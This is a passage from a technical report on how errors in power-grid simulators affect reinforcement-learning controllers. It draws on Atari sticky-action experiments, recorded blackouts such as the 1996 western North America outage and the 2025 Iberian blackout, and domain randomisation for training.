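Atari games provide a cleaner test of memorisation. The original console had no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator-based software researchers use, starts every game in the same state, so the same actions always produce the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this repeatability.

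The Brute stores every history h (the actions and screens so far) as a branch of a tree. After each game it works backwards from the end and updates the value of each action a it took. In a deterministic game the update is

q(h, a) = r + γ max q(h′, b)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, h′ is the history that follows, and the maximum is over the next action b. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so q is a return that the Brute already knows how to obtain. It mostly replays the best sequence found so far, with occasional random actions to look for a better one. It explores less in parts of the tree that it has visited often.

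To make memorisation harder, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. In each frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability ς instead of carrying out the new one. They compared ς = 0 with ς = 0.25, which delays actions by an average of only a third of a frame, or about 6 ms. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training, without and then with sticky actions. In this comparison, Sarsa(λ) learned from hand-designed image features, and DQN used a neural network.

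| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat both learning methods in Asterix and Space Invaders. When sticky actions were turned on, it came last in every game, while the learning methods kept at least 80% of their scores.

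However, the agents trained and played at the same noise level. The Brute failed with sticky actions because long histories almost never repeat, so its tree was of little use. DQN's steady scores show that it can learn with or without noise, but transfer depends on whether a policy trained without noise still performs well when noise appears, and these experiments didn't test that.

Random starting positions did not solve the problem either. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well when only the start of the game varies, because the rest of the game is deterministic. Grid simulators that randomise only the fault's location and duration have the same weakness.

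Determinism can also affect which algorithm looks best. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made sticky actions the default in their research software, *Dopamine*, although none of the four published agents they reimplemented had used them. In Seaquest, the agent that led by a wide margin under the published settings lost its lead under the new ones. Several other settings also changed, so sticky actions may not fully explain the result.

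### Training without noise and testing with it

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a small version of the missing test. Three agents learned the game Breakout without noise and then played with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. One agent's average reward fell from 350.6 to 25.6, another's fell from 302.8 to 26.1, and the third's fell 41% to 130.

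Training with noise helped only modestly. Norton's agents had image-processing layers with fixed random weights, and they failed to learn when sticky actions were at full strength from the start. When the noise increased gradually, three runs that started from the same random layers as the first agent reached 49 to 63. The version trained without noise reached 25.6, about half as much, but the three runs trained for much longer. An agent with ordinary, trainable layers reached 298 with full-strength sticky actions throughout training, so the difficulty was partly due to the fixed layers.

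Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) report the closest modern counterpart to the Khepera experiment in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They evolved controllers with and without noise for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone, then ran them on real hardware. The noise was small, at 5% on measurements and 1% of the permitted range on actions.

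On the cart, the policy trained without noise had a slightly higher worst-case score in simulation than the policy trained with noise (453 against 446). On the real cart, it took 14 to 19 s to settle, depending on the starting position, while the noise-trained policy took 1.2 to 1.7 s. A powerful fan blowing on the cart barely changed the noise-trained policy's times. On the drone, the noise-trained policy flew more smoothly and tracked its course more closely, but the other policy finished faster. A detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer had shown little difference between the two.

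Noise in training does not always help. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained two algorithms on a simulated cart-pole at several levels of white noise, which is random and independent from step to step, and tested each policy at every level. Policies trained without noise were almost always the best, even in noisy tests. Noise on the forces acting on the pole helped slightly when the test was very noisy, but noise on the measurements reduced performance to almost nothing. Longer training did not help.

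Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with simulated walking and running robots. Mild measurement noise badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, while action noise mattered only at higher levels. Part of the problem is that the learning algorithm can fit its early, noisy experience too closely and then learn poorly from later data. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on those two tasks, and the improvement grew with measurement noise.

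These findings are compatible with those of Curcio and colleagues. Glossop and colleagues tested their policies in the same simulator they had trained them in, adding only the injected disturbance, so even a policy trained without noise had learned under the right physics. Real hardware differs from the simulator in other ways, and training with noise can make a policy more cautious, which can help it handle those differences. The size of the noise and the choice of learning algorithm may also affect the results.

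### What carries over to power grids

The robot and Atari results support the argument that a high score in a deterministic simulator is weak evidence of a policy's robustness. They also suggest an easy check for grid controllers. Researchers could rerun a trained policy in the same simulator with random delays and measurement errors that were absent from training. If performance collapsed as it did in Breakout, that would show that the policy depends on exact timing, but passing the check would not show that the simulator's physics is right.

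Simulator noise can accidentally protect a policy against a systematic error. In the load-shedding problem, suppose the simulator keeps H = 5 s but randomly delays the breaker by 0 or 0.1 s. Frequency falls by 0.06 Hz during the longer delay, so the best trigger is now 59.46 Hz instead of 59.4 Hz. On a real grid with H = 4 s and no delay, this trigger keeps frequency 0.06 Hz above the limit, although the inertia constant never varied in training. If the real breaker also takes 0.1 s, frequency drops to 59.385 Hz and the policy fails, because the margin is only large enough for the delay in training and not for the delay and inertia error together.

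Many grid errors are systematic, and step-by-step noise imitates them poorly because it largely cancels out. The wrong inertia constant in the load-shedding problem lowers frequency by an extra 0.015 Hz every 0.1 s, or 0.15 Hz after one second. If training instead adds an independent, normally distributed error to the frequency at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.015 Hz, the standard deviation of the total after ten steps is only 0.015 × √10 ≈ 0.047 Hz. A shortfall of 0.15 Hz or more then occurs in about one episode in 1,300. If training follows Jakobi's advice to vary the simulator between trials, drawing one error per episode and applying it at all ten steps, the same shortfall occurs in about one episode in six.

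Glossop and colleagues' tests support the same conclusion. Policies trained without disturbances performed far worse under a sustained push than under white noise. Even small pushes caused a large drop in performance, though one algorithm tolerated pushes of up to 5 newtons on the cart's motor.

Some grid errors also depend on the state of the system. Air-conditioner motors stall when the voltage is low, and estimates of the rate of change of frequency are worst when a switching event distorts the waveform. Noise of constant size doesn't reproduce either effect. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem in walking robots by using neural networks to generate joint-torque disturbances that depend on the robot's state. These disturbances can represent effects that randomised parameters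 can't, such as nonlinear motors. The resulting policies were more robust to unfamiliar errors, both in simulation and on a real humanoid.

A power-grid version of these experiments would need disturbances of realistic size and form. Jakobi assumed that a simulator's builder knows at least roughly how inaccurate it is. The Khepera team could measure their robot's noise on a bench, but Papadopoulos and colleagues had no comparable records for grid loads.

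## What recorded disturbances show about errors in grid models

Recordings of real disturbances are the best evidence of how wrong grid models are. After a major event, engineers simulate the same sequence of faults and disconnections and compare the result with the measured voltages, power flows and frequency. No learned controller was operating in any of the events described here, so these comparisons test only the grid models. They show which errors can make a simulated grid recover when the real one collapsed, in which case a policy trained on the simulator would learn from the wrong outcome.

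### The outage of 10 August 1996

On 10 August 1996, a 500 kV line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. The 1,300 MW it carried shifted to other lines, and nearby voltages fell. Five minutes later, thirteen generators at the McNary power plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing back and forth across western North America about once every four seconds. Seventy-five seconds after the first McNary trip, the lines from Oregon to California disconnected. The western grid broke into four islands, and the outage affected 7.49 million customers.

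In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt simulated the outage using the region's standard database, which contained data from individual utilities. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's transmission grid.

The standard model greatly overestimated damping, which measures how quickly a swing dies out. With a damping ratio ζ, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times the size of the one before, so a ratio of 5% shrinks the swing by 27% per cycle, while a negative ratio makes it grow. The simulated grid was stable and its swings died out quickly, but the recorded damping was near zero at first and −7.62% just before the break-up, when each swing was about 60% larger than the last. The standard model also did not reproduce the gradual decline in voltage, and its frequency dip was 60%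 as deep as the recorded one.

Kosterev and colleagues then made five corrections. The first was to the Pacific HVDC Intertie, a direct-current link from Oregon to southern California. The database represented it with two terminals and simplified controls that held its power constant. The real link has four terminals, and its older converters at the northern end ran out of control range when the alternating voltage fell low enough. They recovered in the upper part of each voltage swing and ran out again in the next one. Another control function then shifted current regulation to the southern end, which added to the swings.

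The simulation also included automatic generation control, a central system that adjusts power plants to restore frequency and scheduled exchanges between regions. Studies of this kind usually leave it out because it is slow. In 1996 it raised output mainly at plants on the upper Columbia River, which further loaded the already stressed lines and lowered the voltage. Recorded damping fell to −2.66% during this stage.

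The third correction removed the governors from the simulated large steam turbines. In the database, these turbines produced more power as soon as frequency fell, but at many real plants the turbine follows the boiler, which can take minutes to respond. With those governors removed and the hydroelectric ones unchanged, the simulated frequency dip matched the recorded one very closely.

The next corrections to the model concerned plant voltage controls. Several hydroelectric plants had a slow control system that kept each generator's reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage without delivering energy, within its limits. Two other plants held a fixed ratio of reactive to active power instead of supporting the voltage, and at a third plant an operator had turned the reactive output down by hand. Once the simulation included these details, it reproduced the recorded voltages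 in the area.

Even then, the simulated grid was more strongly damped than the real one, so Kosterev and colleagues changed the database's constant-current loads in the Northwest and Canada. They replaced them with a mixture of motors and other load types, because much of the real load that Saturday was air conditioning and irrigation.

| Stage of the event | Recorded swing | Swing in the corrected model |
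|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillation | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After generation control raised output | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

The corrected model matches the recorded event well, though its swings are 2 to 7% too slow and grow by about 49% per cycle at the end instead of 61%. But the researchers used this same event to guide the corrections, and changed the loads specifically to improve the match, so it can't show how well the corrected model would have predicted the next outage. They made the corrections in stages and credit the frequency match to the governors and the voltage match to the plant voltage controls. They give damping figures only for the fully corrected model, so it is unclear how much each correction contributed to the damping.

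All five errors were structural. Each involved a missing control, a response that the real plants did not have, or a load modeled with the wrong equation. Training on randomly drawn parameter values would have covered few of them. The governors are a partial exception, since a simulator could randomly switch them off during training.

### Stalling motors and disappearing loads

The load correction mattered because loads differ in how much they relieve the grid when voltage falls. Simple load models use

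P = P0 × V^n

where P0 is the power at normal voltage, V is the voltage in per unit, and n is 2 for constant impedance, 1 for constant current and 0 for constant power. At 0.9 per unit, these loads draw 81%, 90% and 100% of their normal power. A simulator with n = 2 therefore gives the grid automatic relief that a constant-power load would not.

A motor driving a pump or compressor behaves roughly like a constant-power load until it stalls. Its maximum torque varies with the square of the voltage, so at 0.6 per unit voltage it can produce only 36% of its normal maximum. If the compressor needs more, the motor slows and stops. A stalled motor draws several times its normal current, most of it reactive, and this keeps the voltage too low for the motor to restart. The voltage recovers only once enough stalled motors disconnect, often many seconds later, when their thermal protection trips.

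A small calculation shows how much this changes the control problem. Suppose a source at 1.0 per unit feeds a bus through a reactance of 0.15, and air conditioners at the bus draw a current of 0.4. When they stall, they draw five times as much at normal voltage, which makes them equivalent to a reactive admittance of 2.0. The voltage after the fault has cleared is then

V = 1 / (1 + 0.15 × 2.0) = 0.77

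Shedding a fifth of the motors raises the voltage to 0.81, and shedding three fifths raises it to 0.89. Shedding four fifths raises it to only 0.94, just below the 0.95 in the recovery standard that Huang and colleagues used. With a constant-impedance load of the same normal size, the voltage returns almost to 1.0 as soon as the fault clears. A policy trained on that load would learn to do nothing, because the voltage always recovers without any action.

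The stalling voltage is a model parameter, but a small error in it can have the same effect as an error in the model's structure. For example, if the voltage sags to 0.62 per unit for long enough, no motors stall in a model with a threshold of 0.60, but all of them stall in a model with a threshold of 0.65.

Data centres can disconnect themselves from the grid when voltage sags. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres dropped 3 GW of load within seconds from PJM, the grid serving much of the eastern United States. Losing load raises frequency and voltage. A policy trained on a model in which data centres stay connected might respond to the initial sag by shedding more load when the grid already has too little.

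Models of data-center loads are poorly tested. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reviews ten classes of model and finds evidence for 33 combinations of model and phenomenon, but for 25 of them the evidence includes no electrical measurements. It finds only two comparisons of a standard model with measured events, and both reported a mismatch with the default parameters. Refitting the parameters to each event reduced the error, but nobody had tested the refitted models on an event not used in the fitting, a weakness shared by the 1996 study.

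### Governor response, inertia and network topology

The missing steam-turbine response of 1996 is easy to reproduce with a simple model. A governor with 5% droop would raise its generator's output by the full rated power if frequency fell by 5%. Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses 0.1 per unit of generation and every remaining governor responds this way. Frequency settles where the governors have made up the loss, which is 0.05 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.3 Hz below normal. If only three fifths of the capacity responds, the drop is 0.5 Hz. A simulator in which all the governors work would then show 60% of the true drop, the same ratio as in 1996. (The match is only suggestive, since the real dip also depended on hydroelectric governors, loads and timing.)

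After the same loss of generation, frequency falls to 59.7 Hz in the simulator and 59.5 Hz on the real grid. If it has to stay above 59.6 Hz, a controller trained in the simulator learns that it never needs to shed load for a loss of this size, even though it does on the real grid.

The inertia constant H determines how fast frequency begins to fall, and governors determine where the fall stops. Inertia played a smaller role in the recorded outages than one might expect. It gets a lot of attention because solar and wind plants contribute little of it. Kosterev and colleagues matched the 1996 frequency dip without listing any change to inertia. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, concludes that inertia was more than adequate in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 and played no part in it. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the official investigation's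 simulations indicated that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe.

In both blackouts, though, problems with voltage and damping did more damage than a shortage of power. But when a small island grid loses its largest generator, an error in H would directly change how long the controller has to act. H also varies from hour to hour depending on which generators are running, so even a correct value soon goes out of date.

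Network topology, meaning which lines and transformers are in service, changes too. Before the 1996 outage, two 500 kV lines were already out because of faults and a transformer was out for maintenance. To a first approximation, two regions joined by power lines behave like two weights joined by a spring, and the stiffness of the spring is inversely proportional to the reactance between them. Losing one of two identical lines halves the stiffness and lowers the swing frequency by about 29%. It also makes the voltage sag more for the same power flow. A policy trained on the intact network would then find its actions mistimed and its effect on voltage different from what it had learned. (Wrong line impedances distort the same quantities, and researchers have tested trained controllers against them on simulated networks.)

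*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes how Spanish operators switched in 11 lines to suppress two oscillations in the half hour before the Iberian blackout. Damping rose from near zero to about 6% for the 0.63 Hz oscillation and about 4% for the 0.2 Hz one. Damping of 4% means each swing is 22% smaller than the one before.

Switching in the lines may not be the only reason the oscillation stopped. Operators cut exports to France at the same time, which also helps damp oscillations. Bialek attributes the 0.63 Hz oscillation to a malfunctioning control at a solar plant, in which case it could have stopped because the plant's behaviour changed. The side effect of switching in the lines is not disputed. More lines with less power on each produce more reactive power, which raised the voltage. A controller rewarded only for damping would have learned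 to switch in the lines, and nothing in its reward would have discouraged the overvoltage.

### Odessa and the inverter models

The 1996 corrections mostly concerned large, familiar machines. Errors found more recently in models of solar, wind and battery plants are harder to correct, because much of the plants' behaviour depends on software settings that the people running grid studies may not have.

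In 2022, a disturbance near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants to reduce their output unexpectedly. Plants are supposed to "ride through" such events by staying connected and supporting the grid while the voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal. Shattuck, then an engineer at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), reports in *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* that the investigation covered about 1,700 MW of inverter-based resources, and that none of the submitted models reproduced its plant's ride-through behaviour. These included both phasor models and the more detailed electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, so added detail alone did not solve the problem.

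Grid models can omit several protections and controls or give them the wrong settings. One example is momentary cessation, in which an inverter stops injecting current while the voltage is outside a set range and resumes afterwards. The grid then loses the plant's output just when the voltage needs support. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* lists momentary cessation among the findings that followed four disturbances in California, where solar plants behaved in ways that simulation models had not shown.

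Another is protection based on the phase-locked loop, the part of the inverter's software that tracks the angle of the grid voltage. A fault can shift that angle abruptly. If the software loses track of it, the inverter may disconnect even though the voltage is acceptable. NERC (2023) found such loss-of-synchronism protection at about a quarter of the facilities that reported. It also found that about 5,200 MW of plants had voltage or frequency protection set to trip inside the range where, under the reliability standard, they should not.

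A plant-wide controller can override individual inverters. According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), the Texas grid operator's working group heard in February that wrong frequency measurements during faults had led plant controllers to keep turbines and inverters from operating properly. To reproduce that, a simulator needs to include the controller, its measurement method and the distorted waveform that causes the measurement error. Other wind turbines tripped because of problems such as failed backup power supplies and vibration sensors, which a grid model would hardly be expected to include.

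ESIG (2022), an association of engineers working on renewable integration, said in a webinar on Odessa that modelling certain protections could help greatly in detecting problem settings early, but that modelling all of them is not practical. The most useful protections to include when training a policy are those that many plants share, because a single disturbance can trigger them at many of those plants at once.

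Even when a model includes a plant's protections and controls, their settings are often wrong. NERC (2025) asked plant owners for the settings in their equipment. For 150 plants, it compared those settings with the model files the owners had submitted and with the files used in studies of the whole interconnected grid. The table shows how often the reported settings matched.

| Setting | Match with owner's model file | Match with grid-wide model |
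|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Droop when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Droop when frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| Deadband below 60 Hz | 42% | 35% |
| Deadband above 60 Hz | 40% | 33% |
| Voltage that starts low-voltage ride-through | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage that starts high-voltage ride-through | 52% | 37% |

The deadband is the range of frequency around 60 Hz in which the plant does not respond. Most models correctly represented whether a plant responds to frequency, but misrepresented how much it responds or the frequency at which the response begins. The counts of mismatches do not measure their size, so some may be harmless. They also rely on settings reported by plant owners, many of whom needed manufacturers or consultants to find them.

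Checking a simulator only against another model can miss errors that the two share. For low-voltage ride-through, the values that owners entered from their models matched their model files 93% of the time, but the files matched the equipment only 38% of the time.

Unlike missing protection, wrong settings are errors that training on randomly drawn values could cover, if the ranges were wide enough.

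NERC followed up with a more serious alert in May 2025. *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) states that events since 2016 had unexpectedly removed more than 15,000 MW of generation, that planning had not predicted these events, and that NERC's own studies could not replicate them. Owners and planners had to report back by 18 August, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 3 Alert*, but the recommended actions were voluntary. NERC sent proposed standards on model verification and validation to the federal regulator in November 2025, and they were still under review in February 2026, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026).

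Texas had no ride-through event of 500 MW or more in 2025. That is an encouraging sign about how the plants performed, but it doesn't show whether the models would have predicted the smaller events that occurred.

### What phasor simulation leaves out

A phasor simulator cannot reproduce some of these failures, however good its settings. Inverter protection can respond to the instantaneous voltage or current, which a phasor model does not calculate. For example, if a switching event raises the peak of one voltage cycle by 40% for a millisecond, an inverter set to trip at 130% of the normal peak may disconnect. The rms voltage over the whole 60 Hz cycle rises by only about 5%, so a model that uses average magnitudes would show no reason for the inverter to trip.

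The same limitation affects anything that depends on the shape of the wave, such as unbalanced phases, distortion, or interactions between the fast current controls of neighbouring inverters. A phasor model can include a rule that stands in for one of these effects, for example by disconnecting a plant when the voltage falls below a threshold. The rule has to be based on evidence from a detailed simulation or a recording, because it can't be derived from the phasor equations.

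Phasor and EMT models can also differ in slow behaviour. *Control-Layer Interpretation of Reactive Power Recovery Limits in EMT-RMS Model Benchmarking* (2026) compares the two for one inverter-based plant. Active power agreed closely. In one version of the phasor model, however, reactive power differed from the EMT result by 27 to 32 MVAr (million volt-amperes reactive) in the three tests that started correctly, measured 12.5 to 20 s after the disturbance, when fast transients had long since died out. The difference came from how the plant's controls had been translated into the phasor model, and a voltage controller trained on that version would misestimate the support available from the plant. Because the EMT reference was also a model, the comparison can't establish which one was closer to the real plant.

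### What the Iberian investigation adds

The Iberian blackout is relevant to model error mainly because of protection settings. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European transmission operators, lists many settings that differed from the applicable rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some tripped with no time delay. According to Bialek, generators were tripping on overvoltage while the transmission voltage was still below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. A simulator that assumed plants followed the rules would have kept many of them connected.

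Small rooftop solar systems also tripped, but grid operators could not observe most of them, so the causes of many disconnections remain unknown. This limits any simulation of the event, because the modeller has to guess part of the input.

In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. POWER Magazine reports that the panel also recommended a standard procedure for saving a common snapshot of the European grid model right after a major event, so that later simulations start from the right conditions. The briefing gives no figure for how closely the panel's simulations matched the recordings, so the simulations are weaker evidence about model error than the 1996 comparison. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, describes significant difficulty in getting high-quality data from several Spanish network companies and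 generators.

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) instead reproduces the cascade on the IEEE 39-bus test network. This can show that a proposed mechanism works, but there are no recordings from a test network to compare the simulation with.

When frequency fell, automatic load-shedding schemes disconnected customers, as designed. That load had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage further and more generators tripped. A simulator without overvoltage protection would leave out these trips, so shedding load when frequency falls would look entirely beneficial and training would reinforce it.

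### Measurement error, delay, equipment limits and time step

Errors in a controller's measurements and actions are usually smaller than those caused by leaving a protection out of the model, but they affect every decision. Phasor measurement units, which take synchronised measurements of voltage and current, typically report 30 or 60 times per second in North America. The international standard allows them a total error of 1% in steady conditions and a frequency error of 0.005 Hz. Delay matters more than ordinary measurement noise. In the load-shedding problem described earlier, a breaker delay of 0.1 s let the frequency fall a further 0.075 Hz, fifteen times the permitted frequency error.

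Errors in grid models can be far larger during a fault or a switching event than in steady conditions, as they were for the Texas plant controllers and in the Italian recording of the rate of change of frequency.

Measurements typically take tens of milliseconds to compute and tens to a few hundred more to reach a central controller, and a breaker then needs another 30 to 80 ms to open. Older monitoring systems are slower. One of the voltage records in the 1996 study has only one sample every two seconds.

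The harm a delay does depends on the frequency of the oscillation that the controller is trying to suppress. A delay of τ seconds shifts the controller's response to an oscillation of f hertz by 360 × f × τ degrees. At 0.25 Hz, close to the 1996 swings, a delay of 0.1 s shifts the response by 9 degrees, which hardly matters. A delay of 2 s shifts it by 180 degrees, so a controller meant to oppose the swing would reinforce it. At 5 Hz, where inverter controls can interact, a delay of 0.1 s has the same effect. A policy trained with instantaneous measurements could therefore learn a strong corrective action that makes a real oscillation grow.

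Equipment limits also make the real action differ from the simulated one. About 20% of the facilities in NERC's 2025 survey restricted themselves to a power factor of 0.95 at every output level, which limits reactive power to about a third of active power. At 20% output, such a plant can supply at most 0.07 per unit of reactive power, while an inverter using its full current rating could in principle supply 0.98. A policy that learned voltage control with the full range would reach the limit almost immediately.

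Some equipment is too slow to help in a fast disturbance. Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, needed an operator's decision and manual switching. At 12:32 on the day of the blackout, about 58% of their capacity was connected. The three main losses of generation began less than a minute later and took about twenty seconds. A simulator that let a controller connect the remaining reactors instantly would have made the cascade look easy to stop.

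The simulator's own time step can change the damping. Consider an undamped swing of frequency f, and the simplest stepping rule with a step length of h. With ω = 2πf, each step multiplies the size of the swing by

√(1 + (ωh)²)

so the swing grows although the real one would not. For small steps this is equivalent to a damping ratio of about −πfh. At 0.25 Hz and a step of 0.1 s, that is nearly −8%, as large as the recorded damping just before the 1996 break-up. An implicit version of the rule, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step, has an error of the opposite sign and would make a dangerous swing look well damped. With the 2 ms steps that Huang and colleagues used, the error would be only 0.16%, and better stepping rules reduce it further. This is one of the few mismatches that an engineer can check without any recordings, by halving the step and seeing whether the results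 change.

### Ranking the mismatches

The records support a rough ranking. Protection and load behaviour rank first because they can reverse the outcome of an event and have appeared in many events or affected thousands of megawatts. The governor, direct-current link and plant-control errors of 1996 rank next. They made an unstable grid look stable, but the detailed evidence comes mainly from one outage. The rankings of delay, equipment limits, noise and time step are based more on calculation than on recordings. Inertia ranks low for large grids but would rank higher for a small one. The last column of the table is inferred from how each error changes the simulated grid, since none of the recordings involved a learned policy.

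| Source of mismatch | Kind of error | Time scale | Likely effect on a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter protection and ride-through controls | Structural if missing, parameter if wrongly set | Milliseconds to seconds | Relies on plants that disconnect, or takes actions that trip more of them |
| Stalling motors and self-disconnecting loads | Mostly structural | A tenth of a second to minutes | Sheds too little when motors stall and too much when data centres drop out |
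| Steam-turbine governors | Structural | Seconds to minutes | Waits for a frequency response that does not come |
| Direct-current links, generation control and plant voltage controls | Structural | Seconds to minutes | Expects swings to die out and voltages to hold |
| Network topology | Structural if a line is missing, parameter if its impedance is wrong | Immediate after switching, lasting minutes to days | Misjudges the effect and timing of its actions |
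| Measurement and communication delay | Structural if left out, parameter if the length is wrong | Tens of milliseconds to 2 s | Acts late and can amplify oscillations |
| Equipment limits | Structural if left out, parameter if the limit is wrong | Milliseconds for inverters, minutes for manual switching | Chooses actions that the equipment can't carry out |
| Inertia constant | Parameter | First seconds after a loss of generation | Misjudges how much time it has |
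| Measurement noise | Random, with systematic errors during faults | Milliseconds to half a second | Responds to false readings near a threshold |
| Simulator time step | Numerical | Every step, accumulating over each swing | Learns from swings with the wrong damping |

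## Domain randomisation: training on many versions of the simulator

In domain randomisation, an engineer chooses a probability distribution over uncertain quantities, such as the inertia constant or a delay, and the simulator draws new values from it for each training episode. Jakobi's proposal to vary the simulator between trials was an early version.

### The objective and the training loop

Let ξ be the list of uncertain quantities, p the distribution they come from, and J(π, ξ) the expected return of policy π in a simulator with those values. Ordinary training maximises J(π, ξ₀) for one nominal ξ₀. Domain randomisation maximises the average over the distribution:

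J_DR(π) = E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used this objective to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Their training loop, with one addition for a grid, works as follows:

1. Draw ξ from p and load it into the simulator. On a grid, also solve the power flow again, so that the episode starts from a consistent operating point.
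2. Run one episode with the current policy and some random exploration.
3. Store the measurements, actions, rewards and ξ.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its return on a batch of stored episodes, which come from many different draws.
5. Repeat with a new draw until the average return stops improving.

Peng and colleagues randomised 95 quantities. They sampled the mass of each part of the arm on a logarithmic scale from a quarter to four times its default, so halving and doubling were equally likely. Most values stayed fixed for a whole episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. The policy did not receive ξ, because its value would be unknown on the real robot. A second network, used only during training to estimate returns, received ξ, which makes its estimates less noisy.

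Training used about 100 million steps, or roughly a million episodes, and took eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. Grid simulation can be much slower. A million runs of the 144-bus model mentioned earlier would take eight days on 100 cores, even with the faster solver.

A randomised simulator can still be deterministic within each episode. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) describes a robot simulator that changes masses and inertias on request but produces practically identical trajectories when the same run is repeated. An engineer using such a simulator can record the parameter values drawn for a failed episode and use them to replay it.

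### Load shedding with three inertia constants

In the load-shedding problem, the timer and the frequency trigger scored the same in a simulator with H = 5 s. Suppose instead that each episode uses H = 4, 5 or 6 s with equal probability, and that breakers open without delay. Frequency then falls at 0.75, 0.6 or 0.5 Hz per second and reaches the 59.4 Hz limit after 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 s. Suppose also that the controller must shed the load within 1.2 s, and that each breach of the limit deducts a fixed number of points. The best timer setting is then always one of the three in the table, because with any other setting the controller could wait a little longer without causing another breach.

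| Policy | Lowest frequency with H = 4, 5 and 6 s | Average if a breach costs 0.5 | Average if a breach costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer at 0.8 s | 59.40, 59.52, 59.60 Hz | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Timer at 1.0 s | 59.25, 59.40, 59.50 Hz | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Timer at 1.2 s | 59.10, 59.28, 59.40 Hz | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Trigger at 59.4 Hz | 59.40, 59.40, 59.40 Hz | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trigger now outperforms every timer, whatever the penalty, because it acts at the right moment in all three cases. Randomisation therefore makes training favour policies that use feedback.

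It hasn't made every good score safe. If a breach costs 0.5 points, the best timer is the one set to 1.2 s, which breaches the limit in two cases out of three. The extra waiting time earns more on average than the breaches cost. At a penalty of 0.6 points the three timers tie, and above that the safe timer wins. An average always allows this kind of trade, so the size of the penalty matters as much as the range of H. (Worst-case training, which scores a policy by its worst result, removes the trade.)

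Randomisation also protects only against errors in the parameters it varies. The trigger at 59.4 Hz still has no margin for a slow breaker. If each episode also draws a breaker delay of 0 or 0.1 s with equal probability, that trigger breaches the limit in half the episodes and averages 0.80 points at the lower penalty. The best fixed trigger is then 59.475 Hz, from the earlier comparison, which averages 0.925 points with no breaches.

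### What to randomise on a grid

An engineer could use the ranking of model errors in the previous section to choose what to vary, and the records listed in the last column of the table to set the ranges.

| Quantity | What changes between episodes | Possible basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia constant | Which generators are running | Generation schedules |
| Load mix | Share of motors, stalling voltage, time until stalled motors disconnect | Seasonal load surveys and recorded voltage recoveries |
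| Governors | Droop, and whether each governor responds at all | Plant tests and recorded frequency dips |
| Delays | Measurement, communication and breaker times | Time stamps and breaker tests |
| Topology | Lines and transformers out of service | Outage records |
| Protection settings | Trip thresholds and time delays | Surveys of plant owners |

Some of these quantities are correlated. The inertia constant of a whole grid is the average of its plants' constants, weighted by their rated power, and ordinary inverters contribute zero. If every conventional generator has H = 6 s, the grid's value falls to 5 s when inverters make up a sixth of the capacity and to 4 s when they make up a third. Replacing generators with inverters also removes governors. Drawing inertia and governor response independently would produce many episodes with little inertia and a full governor response, a combination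 unlikely on the real grid. It is better to draw the set of running generators and calculate both from it.

Randomising topology needs similar care, because removing a line at random can leave a network for which the power flow has no solution. The simplest remedy is to discard these cases, but this leaves fewer of the most stressed conditions, which an emergency controller is meant to handle.

### Setting the ranges from data

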